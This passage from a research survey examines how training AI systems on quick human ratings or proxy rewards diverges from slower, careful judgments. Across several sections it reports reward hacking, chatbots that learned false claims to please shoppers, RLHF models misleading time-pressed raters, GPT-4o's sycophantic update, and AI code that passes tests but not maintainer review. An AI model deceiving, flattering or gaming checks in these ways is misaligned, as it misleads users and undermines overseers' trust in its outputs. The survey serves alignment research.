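The curves are only indirect evidence about slow judgments. The gold model stands in for the people who supply the labels, so the experiment shows how a reward model diverges from the labels it was trained on. If those people prefer answers that merely look right, the gold model gives those answers high scores. Gao and colleagues name this gap between labels and what people intend as the main limitation of their work. The gap between fast labels and slow judgments adds to the one they measured.

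### Later measurements

Later studies have found the same rise and fall in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement learning formula to methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. Correcting for answer length did not remove the decline. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found that in models that control robots, a larger *N* increasingly selects actions with overestimated scores. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) calls the pattern remarkably consistent across training methods and model sizes.

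Gao and colleagues had no clear rule for how the amount of labelled data affects the peak. Aouad and colleagues supply one. Their theory and experiments suggest that the largest attainable gain grows roughly as

√min(log *M*, *K*)

where *M* is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and *K* is the KL divergence allowed. More optimisation helps until *K* reaches about log *M*, when the information in the labels runs out. They tested the dependence on *M* with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and up to 8,192 candidates per question, and the predicted curve accounted for 95–99% of the variation in peak gains. By this rule, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises the attainable gain by only about 41%.

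In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained language models to write stories, using other language models as judges. Their gold standard was a larger judge trained on Reddit votes. In one run with a judge that reasoned before giving its verdict, the writer's gold rating rose to 803 and then fell to 501, on a scale like that of chess ratings. With reasoning judges, the gold rating peaked at about step 130 for the largest writer, at about step 320 for the next largest, and near the end of training for the two smallest. Gao and colleagues had found that a larger model did not peak earlier, but they compared only two sizes.

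Judges that reasoned agreed with the gold standard more often on a fixed test than judges that answered directly. Yet training with the direct judges produced the better-rated writer in seven of eight matched comparisons. High accuracy on ordinary examples evidently did not guarantee a good training signal. But the gold judge also answered directly, so it may have shared some preferences with the direct judges. When Raychev and colleagues asked a different judge to compare some of the stories, it favoured those by writers trained with the direct judges in only 42 of 80 cases.

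### When the slow judgment need not fall

Light optimisation may stop before it does any harm. In the lecture example, a developer who stopped when the effort ran out would have kept the slow score at 8.1. Similarly, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that raising a robot's objective also raises the person's utility as long as the robot stays close to the starting point, the objective covers the attributes that currently matter most to the person, and the robot does not waste resources.

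Staying close in KL divergence is a weaker safeguard. Kwa and colleagues prove that under heavy-tailed errors, a system can earn an arbitrarily high average reward with almost no KL divergence. It behaves normally nearly all the time and occasionally produces an output with an enormous score, so people get practically no benefit. Two reward models they tested seemed to have light tails, which is reassuring, but the paper's guarantee for light tails also requires errors to be independent of quality, and they doubt that this holds in practice.

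Better fast labels postpone the fall and make it smaller. If quick raters noticed accuracy twice as well, so that the fast score was 2√*c* + 3√*p*, the slow score would rise to 8.7 and then fall to 7.9, instead of falling from 8.1 to 6. If the fast label captured the full effect of a change in the system on the slow judgment, as Prentice's condition for surrogate endpoints requires, the two would not diverge.

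Serious failures may also be uncommon at the levels of selection that people use. Gui and colleagues examined 65 combinations of reward model and task, with up to 32 candidate answers per question. The top-scoring eighth of answers was worse than average in only six combinations, all of which involved writing code. Selecting with one reward model improved the answers when there were two candidates but then made them worse as more were added, while selecting with three others made the answers worse from the start. A computer could check the answers to all the tasks, so the study does not cover the subtler judgments that take people hours.

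One remedy is to subtract a penalty from the scores of unfamiliar answers, as *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) does. On school maths problems, ordinary best-of-*N* improved and then declined, but the version with the penalty kept improving. Another remedy is to retrain the reward model on fresh labels as the system changes. According to *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), this reduces overoptimisation, though the benefit starts to level off after three rounds.

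Both remedies correct a reward model that mispredicts what its labellers would say, but they don't remove errors that the labellers share. An output that fools the labellers may look familiar, and fresh labels will repeat the mistake.

### Why fast labels do not reveal the turning point

In the lecture example, the fast score rises from 4 to 9.5 to 10 and doesn't show when the slow score starts to fall. The gains in the fast score shrink, but this also happens when the slow score is still improving. In the Gaussian case, for instance, each further increase in *N* adds less to both scores, but neither falls.

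The reward model's own scores are no better as a warning. When Gui and colleagues tried to predict where a limit on the number of candidates would help, the spread of the top scores did worse than chance. The average quality of the top-scoring outputs and the reward model's ordinary accuracy at ranking answers both did very well, but a developer who has only fast labels cannot calculate either, because both require correct answers. Khalaf and colleagues' method for finding the best stopping point likewise needs true scores as well as proxy scores.

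Automated evaluators can hide the problem further if they learn alongside the system. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) warns that systems and evaluators may adapt to each other while performance by independent standards stagnates or declines.

Even slow, careful judges can miss the turning point if they judge too early. Gui and colleagues prove that a flaw in the top-scoring fraction δ of outputs can change the average result of best-of-*N* by at most *N*δ times the full range of quality. A flaw in the top 0.1% therefore has almost no effect when *N* is 10, and careful judges studying the winners would probably find nothing wrong. They need to judge outputs produced at the system's current level of optimisation, and judge new ones whenever that level rises.

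Such checks need far fewer slow judgments than training would. Researchers need about 400 slow judgments from each of two stages of training to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop of a fifth of a standard deviation between them. At five hours each, those 800 judgments would take 4,000 hours, or two years of full-time work for one person. Detecting a drop of half a standard deviation would take about 630 hours.

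## Evidence of divergence in trained systems

Studies of trained systems have compared quick approval with checks that are much less demanding than five-hour judgments: shoppers' opinions after a purchase, answer keys, what users say they want to see, and expert code review. Some of these come much closer to a slow judgment than others.

### Advisers trained on immediate ratings

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained chatbots to advise shoppers, restaurant customers and people choosing online courses. In the shopping task, a customer picks one of three products, or none, and has a firm requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. The chatbot has a table of every product's features, but the customer has to ask about them. The researchers scored each choice by its "true utility". Buying nothing scores 0 and buying an unsuitable product scores −1. A suitable purchase scores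 the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price the customer paid, so the best possible score is 1.

One version of each chatbot learned from immediate ratings, which the customer gave at the end of the conversation. Another learned from hindsight ratings, given after the customer had made a choice and found out whether the product met the requirement. The chatbots were small open models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, trained on 10,000 comparisons per task. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, simulated the customer and the outcomes and supplied the ratings, so no human rated anything during training.

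During training on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose throughout while true utility fell. With standard reinforcement learning on Llama-2-7B, satisfaction ended at 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1 and true utility at −0.71, so most customers bought something unsuitable. Training on hindsight ratings brought satisfaction to only 0.41, but true utility rose to 0.18. The restaurant and course advisers showed the same pattern.

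In these curves, utility fell from the start, whereas Evans predicted early success. This is probably because customers could not check the chatbot's claims, so a false claim pleased them as much as a true one, and the chatbot could make false claims from the first day of training.

The researchers then tested Llama-3-8B chatbots with 200 people. Each person took part in one of ten shopping scenarios and consulted a randomly assigned chatbot. After choosing, they rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement, and everyone rated the service again. Buyers could also return the product, and the researchers counted a return as regret.

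| | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Hindsight rating (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots' immediate ratings did not differ significantly. The difference was 0.05 points, about a third of its standard error, while the difference in hindsight ratings was 1.06 points, more than five standard errors. Immediate ratings also failed Prentice's condition for a surrogate, because among customers who gave the same immediate rating, knowing how the chatbot had been trained would still have helped to predict whether the purchase was a good one. Immediate ratings correlated with true utility for the chatbot trained on hindsight ratings but had no significant correlation with it for the other chatbot.

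### Why imperfect simulations still help

An immediate rating depends on what the customer expects to happen, and the chatbot can change that expectation by what it says. In the hindsight version, a separate simulation produces the outcome without seeing the conversation. The simulation may be wrong, but its errors don't depend on whether the chatbot told the truth, so the chatbot gains nothing by raising false hopes.

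If the simulation reports the wrong outcome 20% of the time, a chatbot that steers a customer to a suitable television gets a good report 80% of the time, and one that sells an unsuitable television through a false claim gets a good report 20% of the time, so honest advice is still rewarded more often. The simulation's mistakes act as random error, which averages out over many comparisons. When Liang and colleagues replaced the large simulator with the chatbot's own, much weaker model, true utility fell only from 0.18 to 0.12.

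This protection is incomplete because the chatbot still influences which product the customer buys. If the simulator wrongly predicted that expensive televisions always satisfy people, a chatbot could get high ratings by recommending them. Running more simulations would not remove this error, because they would all share it.

Customers in the main experiments also learned only about the product they had bought. In one example, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. The chatbot trained on hindsight ratings recommended a suitable model at $950 and said it was the only one, although another suitable model cost $770. The customer had no reason to complain, since the dishwasher had adjustable racks.

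A simulation also has to stop somewhere. Liang and colleagues prove that stopping after *N* steps changes the estimated difference in utility between two chatbots by at most

γ^(*N*+1) × (*r*max − *r*min) / (1 − γ)

where γ, a number below 1, sets how much less each later step counts, and *r*max and *r*min are the highest and lowest rewards possible in one step. If γ is 0.9, the limit is about 1.1 times the range of one step's reward after 20 steps, but only about 0.05 times that range after 50. For a television, one step may be enough. Advice on a career would need a long simulation, and the bound does not cover mistakes in the simulation itself.

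The hindsight rating is still far from a slow judgment. The median participant finished the study in just under five minutes, and nobody spent their own money. The experiment gave participants the one fact that research would have uncovered, and they did no research themselves between the two ratings. The hindsight rating therefore reflects the outside information that goes into a slow judgment, but little of the reasoning.

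Using a language model as the training customer is a smaller weakness. In a separate check, the model's preference matched that of most human participants in all ten scenarios. This is encouraging, but also compatible with a true agreement rate as low as about 74%.

### Raters with three to ten minutes

Unlike customers in the shopping experiment, who could only take the chatbot's word, raters in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) could check the work. The two tasks were the *QuALITY* reading test, cut down to two possible answers per question, and a collection of programming problems called APPS. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, with the passage in front of them. Ten students who knew Python had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on tests they wrote themselves.

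The slower standard was an answer key. For the reading questions, it came from *QuALITY*'s careful readers, who had no time limit, and for the programs, from an average of 34 tests per problem. The researchers sampled 250 questions from each task and collected ratings of a model's outputs from before and after RLHF, without telling raters which version they were judging.

The reading task used two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of arguments about reading questions and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. In the programming task, the model being trained was rewarded for passing the two easiest tests, because raters in a pilot had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

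| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Raters' error rate, before and after | Share of wrong outputs approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Chatbot Arena reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. With the task-specific reward, raters did worse than chance. They had not reduced their effort, since they used the full three minutes on reading questions before and after RLHF and spent slightly longer on programs after it (558 seconds against 540). When Wen and colleagues trained models on the answer key instead, correctness did improve, and raters mistook the models' wrong outputs for correct ones far less often. This suggests that the imperfect reward, rather than reinforcement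 learning itself, caused the problem.

### The 2026 critique

Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll reran this experiment's code, intending to build on it. Their critique, ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), reports major bugs. During training, the code cut each story to fewer than 500 tokens (words or pieces of words), although the average passage has about 5,000. They estimate that this made 86–88% of the questions impossible to answer. The reward models were never given the story, so they had no means of recognising a right answer.

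In reruns of the original setup, the trained model chose the same letter about 98% of the time, regardless of the question. The programming task had a milder version of this problem. The code cut off roughly a third of the task descriptions and limited the length of the programs.

The critics corrected one of the three settings, the reading task with the Chatbot Arena reward. They gave both models the full story, switched to a newer language model, Llama 3.1, and made some smaller changes. Accuracy then rose with the reward during training, from 49% to 72%, so the divergence was not reproduced.

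They also ran a version that kept the newer model and the smaller changes but again shortened the stories and withheld them from the reward model. As expected, accuracy stayed close to chance, but it no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains why the original system could not improve, but not fully why its accuracy fell. That decline must have depended partly on the older model or on one of the other details.

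Wen's team told the critics that it had limited the information deliberately, because hurried human raters cannot read everything either. This argument has some merit as a reason to withhold the passage from the reward model, since a rater with no time to open the passage is in much the same position. But it does not justify withholding the passage from the system being trained, and the original paper mentions neither restriction.

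The critique does not overturn the human ratings. Human raters with access to the passage approved more of the wrong answers after training, and the critics did not rerun that part of the study. They also did not rerun the task-specific reading setting or train new models on the programming task. They accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and doubt only that this experiment shows how strong that incentive is in ordinary RLHF.

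The rerun also fits the theory of divergence better than it first appears. A system takes a shortcut when genuine improvement is harder, and the bugs had made genuine improvement impossible on most reading questions. Once the story was available, reading it was evidently the easiest way to earn the reward.

In the reading task, the careful readers averaged about as long per question as the raters here had, so the answer key does not reflect very slow judgment. The programming tests are thorough but involve no human judgment when they run. The study therefore compares hurried opinions with correct answers, which slow judgments would probably match in these tasks.

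### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case in a commercial product began on April 24, 2025, when OpenAI started releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The updated model was sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI had reason to think these ratings were useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that this reward and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

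Before the release, OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good, as did its A/B tests, in which a small number of users tried the new version. Some of the expert testers, who spend a lot of time talking to each new model, reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, though none explicitly named sycophancy. No evaluation in the release process measured sycophancy. Managers had to choose between the testers' unease and the users' apparent approval, and they released the update.

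By Sunday, April 27, two days after completing the release, OpenAI had seen enough to change the model's instructions. It began restoring the previous version the next day. OpenAI later said that launching was the wrong call and committed to blocking future releases over qualitative concerns, even when A/B tests look good.

The A/B tests were a poor check because they relied on thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. A model trained to earn more thumbs-up clicks will tend to do well on a test that counts them. Any error common to users' clicks during training would have reappeared in the test.

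Both slower judgments, the testers' impressions and the company's verdict after release, drew on hours or days of experience with the model, so they are closer to real deliberation than a rating after five minutes. However, the episode is limited evidence about cause, because OpenAI changed several things at once, called its explanation an early assessment, and published no figures that would separate the effect of the thumbs-up data from the rest.

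### Rating the same advice two days later

People who act on a chatbot's advice usually do so after they have rated the conversation. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a browser extension called BITE to collect a second, later judgment. BITE first asks for a rating when someone finishes a conversation with a chatbot about, say, travel or homework. It then watches for an email, such as a hotel booking, that is on the same topic and shares enough words with the conversation. When it finds one, it asks whether the person would now rate the conversation differently.

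Eight people used BITE for two weeks. It captured 182 conversations, and 71 of them received both ratings, on average 44 hours apart. The changes were mostly for the worse:

| Quality | Ratings raised | Ratings lowered | Average change | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 18 | 36 | −0.32 | above 0.1 |
| Trust | 8 | 32 | −0.38 | 0.045 |
| Accuracy | 3 | 20 | −0.28 | above 0.1 |
| Clarity | 0 | 29 | −0.75 | 0.068 |
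| Harmfulness | 15 | 0 | +0.21 | 0.083 |

Only the fall in trust was statistically significant, and only barely. If nothing had changed, five independent tests would produce at least one significant result about 23% of the time. Clarity fell in 29 conversations and rose in none. Counting each conversation separately would give a *p*-value far smaller than 0.068, so the test presumably compared averages for the eight participants.

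The interviews help explain the changes. One participant repeated ChatGPT's description of a workplace policy to colleagues with complete confidence, until one of them pointed out that the policy had been repealed. Another tried a recipe, found parts of it confusing and turned to YouTube. A third discussed a school project, then read several papers and raised the ratings for accuracy and relevance.

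Events like these turn a fast label into a slower one, and no other study here leaves as much time between two ratings by the same person. But participants may not have thought about the advice during those 44 hours. A matching email does not prove that the person acted on the advice, and Gebreegziabher and colleagues acknowledge that some changes could reflect hindsight bias, the tendency to feel afterwards that one should have known. About 69% of the captured conversations concerned homework. BITE also didn't train a model on either kind of rating, so it can detect a gap between early and late opinions, but not whether optimisation widens it.

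### Engagement and what users say they want

Social media companies were optimising for fast signals well before chatbots became popular. In April 2023, Twitter's ranking algorithm chose tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, including replies, retweets and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes. In Twitter's own randomised experiments, people had spent more time on the site with this ranking than with tweets shown newest first, so the ranking was a success by the fast signal.

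*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) examined whether Twitter users wanted to see the tweets the platform's algorithm chose for them. The researchers recruited 806 users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the algorithm had chosen for each person, and the researchers gathered the ten latest tweets from the accounts that person followed. Participants saw both sets in random order and answered questions about each tweet, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it. The researchers had preregistered their hypotheses and analysis.

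Participants did not prefer the political tweets the algorithm selected. These tweets were angrier than the latest tweets by 0.47 standard deviations, and more partisan and more hostile to the other political side by 0.24 each. They also left readers feeling worse about that side. Both sets came from the same people's feeds, so the accounts they chose to follow can't explain the difference.

Milli and colleagues also considered a hypothetical feed that ranked the collected tweets by participants' answers about what they wanted to see. It contained less anger and hostility, but possibly more content that agreed with the reader's politics. Participants may therefore have preferred a feed that they would question after longer reflection.

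The answers in this study were also fast labels. Participants answered several questions about each of up to 20 tweets, so they can't have spent long on any of them. Their stated preferences differ from clicks mainly because the survey made them consider the question at all. It is notable that this changed the result, but it is only weak evidence of what they would conclude after an hour of thought.

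In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) interviewed 20 American social media users aged 18 to 24 who said they wanted high-quality news but engaged with posts from unreliable sources. Each participant then took the role of a designer and put together a news feed for an imaginary person. These feeds used more reliable sources than a feed that maximised engagement, and participants found them more satisfying.

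This exercise required people to weigh accuracy and variety against entertainment, which is closer to deliberation than answering a survey. But participants were choosing for somebody else, and people are often more high-minded about what others should read. The researchers also excluded anyone whose behaviour matched their stated preferences, so the interviews cannot show how common a gap between the two is. The recruitment figures give a rough idea, since only four of the 38 people who passed the other checks showed no gap.

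### Code that passes its tests

In software projects, automatic tests can run in seconds, whereas maintainers take longer to read a proposed change, called a pull request, and decide whether to merge it. The tests serve as a proxy for the maintainers' judgment, just as fast human labels do for slow human judgments, and developers increasingly use such checks as rewards when training models.

METR, an AI evaluation organisation, gave 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects to an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet (*Research Update*, 2025). The agent's code passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time. METR's staff then read 15 of its pull requests, including four that had passed, and judged that none was ready to merge. They estimated that the four passing pull requests would each need another 26 minutes of work on average, about a third of the time people had taken to do the tasks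 from scratch. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation.

Four pull requests are too few to establish a rate, and the reviewers did not maintain the projects. A larger study, METR (2026), corrected both faults. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 pull requests by five AI models and 47 human-written ones that the projects had accepted years before, without knowing which were which. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark that grades code with automatic tests.

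The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human pull requests, although all of them had been merged before. Expert judgment is evidently noisy too, so METR expressed the AI results as a percentage of this human rate. On that scale, the models scored 24 points lower with maintainers than with the automatic tests, compared with 35 points lower without the adjustment. Roughly half of the AI pull requests that passed the tests would not have been merged, even allowing for the maintainers' inconsistency.

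From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, the number of pull requests that passed the tests rose from 51 to 60, but the share that maintainers would merge hardly changed. Most of the additional passing pull requests fell short on code quality. The next Claude model in the study, Sonnet 4.5, improved mainly in code quality. Maintainer approval, the slower judgment, therefore stalled for a while as test results improved and then recovered, without collapsing.

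Over the whole period, test scores rose about 10 points a year faster than maintainers' approval, but METR calls this weak evidence. The difference shrinks to 4 points, with a standard error of 12, among models that were the best available at release. The study also did not compare models trained in different ways, so its results can't show that training on tests caused the gap.

Tests can also reject valid solutions. OpenAI pointed out in a post on coding evaluations that tests from real pull requests are sometimes too strict because developers wrote them to check one particular solution. But when METR's maintainers looked at 27 tasks on which AI code had failed the tests, they found only one where the tests had rejected a valid solution, so overly strict tests probably explain little of the gap.

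The maintainers' review comes closest, of all the human checks in these studies, to a slow judgment that people already make in their normal work. The maintainers read each change as they normally would, but without their usual automated checks. The agents had only one attempt, whereas human programmers usually revise their work after a first review. The newest model dates from 2025, and METR expects that better instructions alone would fix many of the problems.

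### The evidence in order of strength

The table ranks the studies by how well they support the claim that optimising a fast signal can stall or lower a slower judgment.

| Rank | Evidence | Slower check | Reason for its place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Liang and colleagues | Rating after learning the outcome | Compared two ways of training, then tested real people at random; artificial task |
| 2 | Milli and colleagues | Survey answer about each tweet | Large, preregistered study of a real product; the check was itself quick |
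| 3 | Wen and colleagues, programming | Thorough automatic tests | Human raters and a useful control; damaged inputs, and nobody has rerun it |
| 4 | METR, 2026 | Review by maintainers | The best human check; no comparison of training methods |
| 5 | OpenAI on GPT-4o | Expert testers and experience after release | A real failure after adding a fast label; several causes at once |
| 6 | Gebreegziabher and colleagues | Second rating after two days | Realistic delay; eight people and no training |
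| 7 | METR, 2025 | Review by METR's staff | Only four pull requests that passed the tests |
| 8 | Wen and colleagues, reading | Answers of careful readers | The one setting that critics repaired gave the opposite result |
| 9 | Kim and colleagues | A feed designed for someone else | Selected people who already showed the gap |

METR's 2026 study would rank first if the question were only whether experts reject work that a quick check accepts. It ranks lower here because a gap between the check and expert judgment can exist without optimisation causing it, and because maintainers' approval of the models rose over the period.

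Liang and colleagues rank first, even though their hindsight ratings took only minutes, because they changed the training signal and measured the effects. None of the nine studies tracked careful human judgments over the course of training, so the evidence for the full curve of early gains and a later fall still comes from experiments in which one model replaces the human judges of another.

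## Training on many fast labels and a few slow ones

A developer who expects fast labels and slow judgments to differ can pay for some of each. In Ought's pilot, simple models did better when more of the budget went to slower answers, but the pilot compared only two mixtures. Later experiments with language models tested a much wider range of mixtures.

### Dividing a budget

In *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, Mallen and Belrose (2024) priced a correct label at $1 and a weak label, which is more often wrong, at $0.10. These prices are hypothetical and only set the ratio between the two costs. The tasks were yes-or-no versions of standard language tests, such as judging whether a proposed answer to a science question is right. Mallen and Belrose trained Llama-3 8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, first on weak labels until it stopped improving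 and then on correct labels for different questions. The labeling budget also covered the labels they held back to decide when to stop training.

The best division depended on the budget. Up to $64, buying only weak labels was best, because 64 correct labels are too few for the model to learn the task, while 640 weak ones at least improve it somewhat. Between $256 and $512, a mixture was best. The model had by then learned most of what it could from weak labels, so spending the next dollar on a correct label helped more. From $1,024 upwards, the developer could afford enough correct labels to do without weak ones.

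The table shows the best accuracy at each budget, averaged over three of the tasks:

| Budget | Share of labels that were weak | Accuracy | Accuracy with two examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| $17 | 100% | 60% | 63% |
| $65 | 100% | 70% | 75% |
| $257 | 90% | 77% | 77% |
| $1,025 | 30% | 82% | 84% |
| $4,097 | 0% | 87% | 88% |

The second column counts labels, not dollars. With a budget of $257, nine weak labels for each correct one means about 1,200 weak labels and 135 correct ones, so each kind takes roughly half the money. At $1,025, the weak labels cost only about $42, so the best division was already close to buying only correct labels. For the last column, Mallen and Belrose put two weakly labelled examples before every question, which probably made the task clearer to the model. Performance depended heavily on the quality of the training labels but hardly at all on the quality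 of those examples.

Larger models needed fewer correct labels. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, even 1,024 correct labels did not reliably bring out the knowledge in Llama-3 8B, while 256 brought out most of the knowledge in the 70-billion-parameter version. GPT-4o-mini reached 92% with ten correct labels, the fewest that OpenAI's training service accepts. Mallen and Belrose call this weak evidence, partly because OpenAI may have prepared its model in ways that made the exam easy. If the trend holds, today's much stronger models should need few correct labels on questions like these.

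These budgets would be much larger for slow judgments. At five hours each, 257 slow judgments would take 1,285 hours, and 1,024 would take 5,120 hours, or about two and a half years of one person's work. Each would also cost 600 times as much as a fast label, instead of ten times as much, so it would almost always make sense to buy some fast labels unless they did harm.

Fast labels could do harm if the model learned the labellers' mistakes, and the experiment is a poor guide to that risk. Its weak labels came from small language models, mostly one with half a billion parameters, rather than from hurried people. Mallen and Belrose had first trained each small model on 8,000 correct labels, which do not count towards the budgets. The small models therefore make the errors of a labeller that learned from correct answers but could not apply them everywhere. Hurried people who overrate a confident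 lecture have never seen the careful verdict, and they all miss the same errors for the same reason.

### Weak-to-strong generalisation

Mallen and Belrose took their set-up from Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. That team, at OpenAI, wanted to know how people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, and used a small model in place of the person. They trained the small model on correct labels, then trained a strong model, the "student", on the small model's answers to new questions. They also trained a second copy of the strong model on correct labels to find out how well it could do, which they called the ceiling. The main measure was

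performance gap recovered = (student − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

If the small model is right 70% of the time, the ceiling is 90%, and the student reaches 80%, the student has recovered half the gap. EleutherAI, Mallen and Belrose's research group, points out in a follow-up that a student scores 0 if it imitates its supervisor perfectly, including the mistakes.

Burns and colleagues suggest that a strong student model can outperform its only teacher because it has already learned the relevant concepts from its earlier training, so the labels only have to indicate which concept people want. If the mistakes in the labels follow no pattern that the student can easily learn, it applies the intended concept without reproducing the mistakes.

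The results varied by task. On 22 language datasets, the largest students often recovered more than half the gap. An additional training term rewarded the student for being confident in its own predictions, even when they contradicted the labels. With the largest student and the smallest supervisor, this term raised the median share of the gap recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%. On chess puzzles, students recovered over 40% of the gap when student and supervisor were close in size, but almost none with the smallest supervisors. In reward modelling, students usually recovered only about 10%.

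Reward modelling is the task closest to predicting slow judgments, so the poor result there is discouraging. The task also used people's ordinary comparisons of ChatGPT's answers as its "correct" labels. Even a student that recovered the whole gap would have learned to predict those comparisons, which might still be far from what the same people would conclude after a day's research.

When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy on the correct labels often rose and then fell before it had seen all the training data once. Stopping at the peak would have recovered about five more percentage points of the gap in reward modelling and 15 on the language datasets. Burns and colleagues describe this as cheating because it requires correct labels, which their hypothetical supervisor doesn't have. A developer with a few hundred slow judgments could use them as the correct labels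 to choose when to stop, which is probably one of the uses that needs the fewest labels.

### Copying the labeller's mistakes

In these experiments, larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller students. Burns and colleagues warn that this may not hold when the supervisors are people. A language model learns from an enormous amount of human writing and may become very good at predicting what people will say, including their mistakes. The students in these experiments had no comparable training beforehand in predicting a small language model's errors.

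They tested this worry by keeping the accuracy of the labels fixed and changing which ones were wrong. Students often kept improving throughout training when the wrong labels fell at random, but picked up the mistakes much sooner when the errors all fell on the longest questions. In the most extreme test, the researchers added a sentence to each question stating the weak label, so the student could repeat it. The average share of the gap recovered fell from about 0.2 to 0.002 without the confidence term, and from about 0.8 to 0.046 with it.

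The errors that human raters share are more like the long questions than the random ones. Raters share a taste for polish and confidence, and a language model can easily recognise both. The budgets in Mallen and Belrose's experiment therefore probably overstate how useful hurried human labels would be, and a developer using human labels should expect to spend more on slow judgments. As a more realistic check, Burns and colleagues suggested having third graders label data for the strongest available models.

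Later work has narrowed down when weak supervision succeeds. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives limits on the student's error and concludes that the weak labeller must be accurate and calibrated, and that the student should not train on its labels for too long. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) stresses checking whether the strong model can already answer a question before trying to improve the supervision. *DC-W2S* (2026) selects the most valuable subsets of noisy labels for training reward models that judge biological reasoning.

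*Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues, 2025) reports that the student often did worse than its weak supervisors when the test data differed in kind from the training data. The paper's remedy, in which the student learns how much weight to give each of several supervisors, beat the alternatives by more than 30% on such data. Optimisation also produces outputs unlike those in the training data, so a reward model that is more accurate than its labellers on ordinary outputs could lose that advantage when a developer starts to rely on it.

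*Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) explains mathematically why a labeller's accuracy is a poor guide to its usefulness. Li and Cai study student models whose predictions depend linearly on the labels. Such a student filters out the part of a labeller's error that it cannot represent and inherits the rest. In one example, two sets of labellers both have an average squared error of 5, but the student's error is 3 with one set and 6 with the other. A student can filter out hurried raters' random slips, but it will probably inherit any bias they have toward confident speakers.

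### Estimating the pattern of errors

Slow judgments can do more than add a few good examples to the training data. They can also show how the fast labels go wrong. Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2018), in *Using Trusted Data to Train Deep Networks on Labels Corrupted by Severe Noise*, use a small trusted set to estimate a table of error rates, then use the table to correct what a model learns from the rest. They call the method Gold Loss Correction. It has four steps:

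1. Train a model on the cheap labels, so that it predicts which cheap label an item would receive.
2. Run this model on the trusted items. For all items whose correct label is *i*, average the probability it gives to each cheap label *j*. The result estimates *C*ij, the chance that an item of type *i* receives cheap label *j*.
3. Train a second model to predict the correct label. On untrusted items, convert its prediction through *C* into a prediction of the cheap label before comparing it with the cheap label. On trusted items, compare it with the correct label directly.
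4. When using the second model, leave out the conversion.

Suppose hurried readers call 90% of sound articles and 40% of misleading articles sound. If the second model gives an article a 20% chance of being sound, the conversion predicts that 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 40% = 50% of readers will call it sound. So when readers split evenly over an article, the second model learns to give it a 20% chance of being sound. A model trained on the same labels without the conversion would learn to give it a 50% chance.

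The weakness is that *C* contains only one error rate for all misleading articles. Suppose half of them are polished and fool 80% of readers, while the other half are clumsy and fool nobody. The average is still 40%, but when 80% of readers call a polished misleading article sound, the corrected model can fit their labels only by giving the article an 80% chance of being sound. The correction therefore fails on the articles that readers misjudge most often. Training directly on the trusted items helps a little with errors that vary from item to item, though Hendrycks and colleagues attribute most of the method's gains to *C*.

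Their experiments show how much depends on the kind of error. One set used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. When the researchers systematically switched labels from one category to another, and trusted 5% of the data, the average error over all rates of switching was 53.3% without correction and 6.6% with it. They also took labels from a poorly trained image classifier that was right only 40% of the time:

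| Share of data trusted | Error, trusted labels only | Error, all labels uncorrected | Error, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 62.9% | 28.3% | 26.9% |
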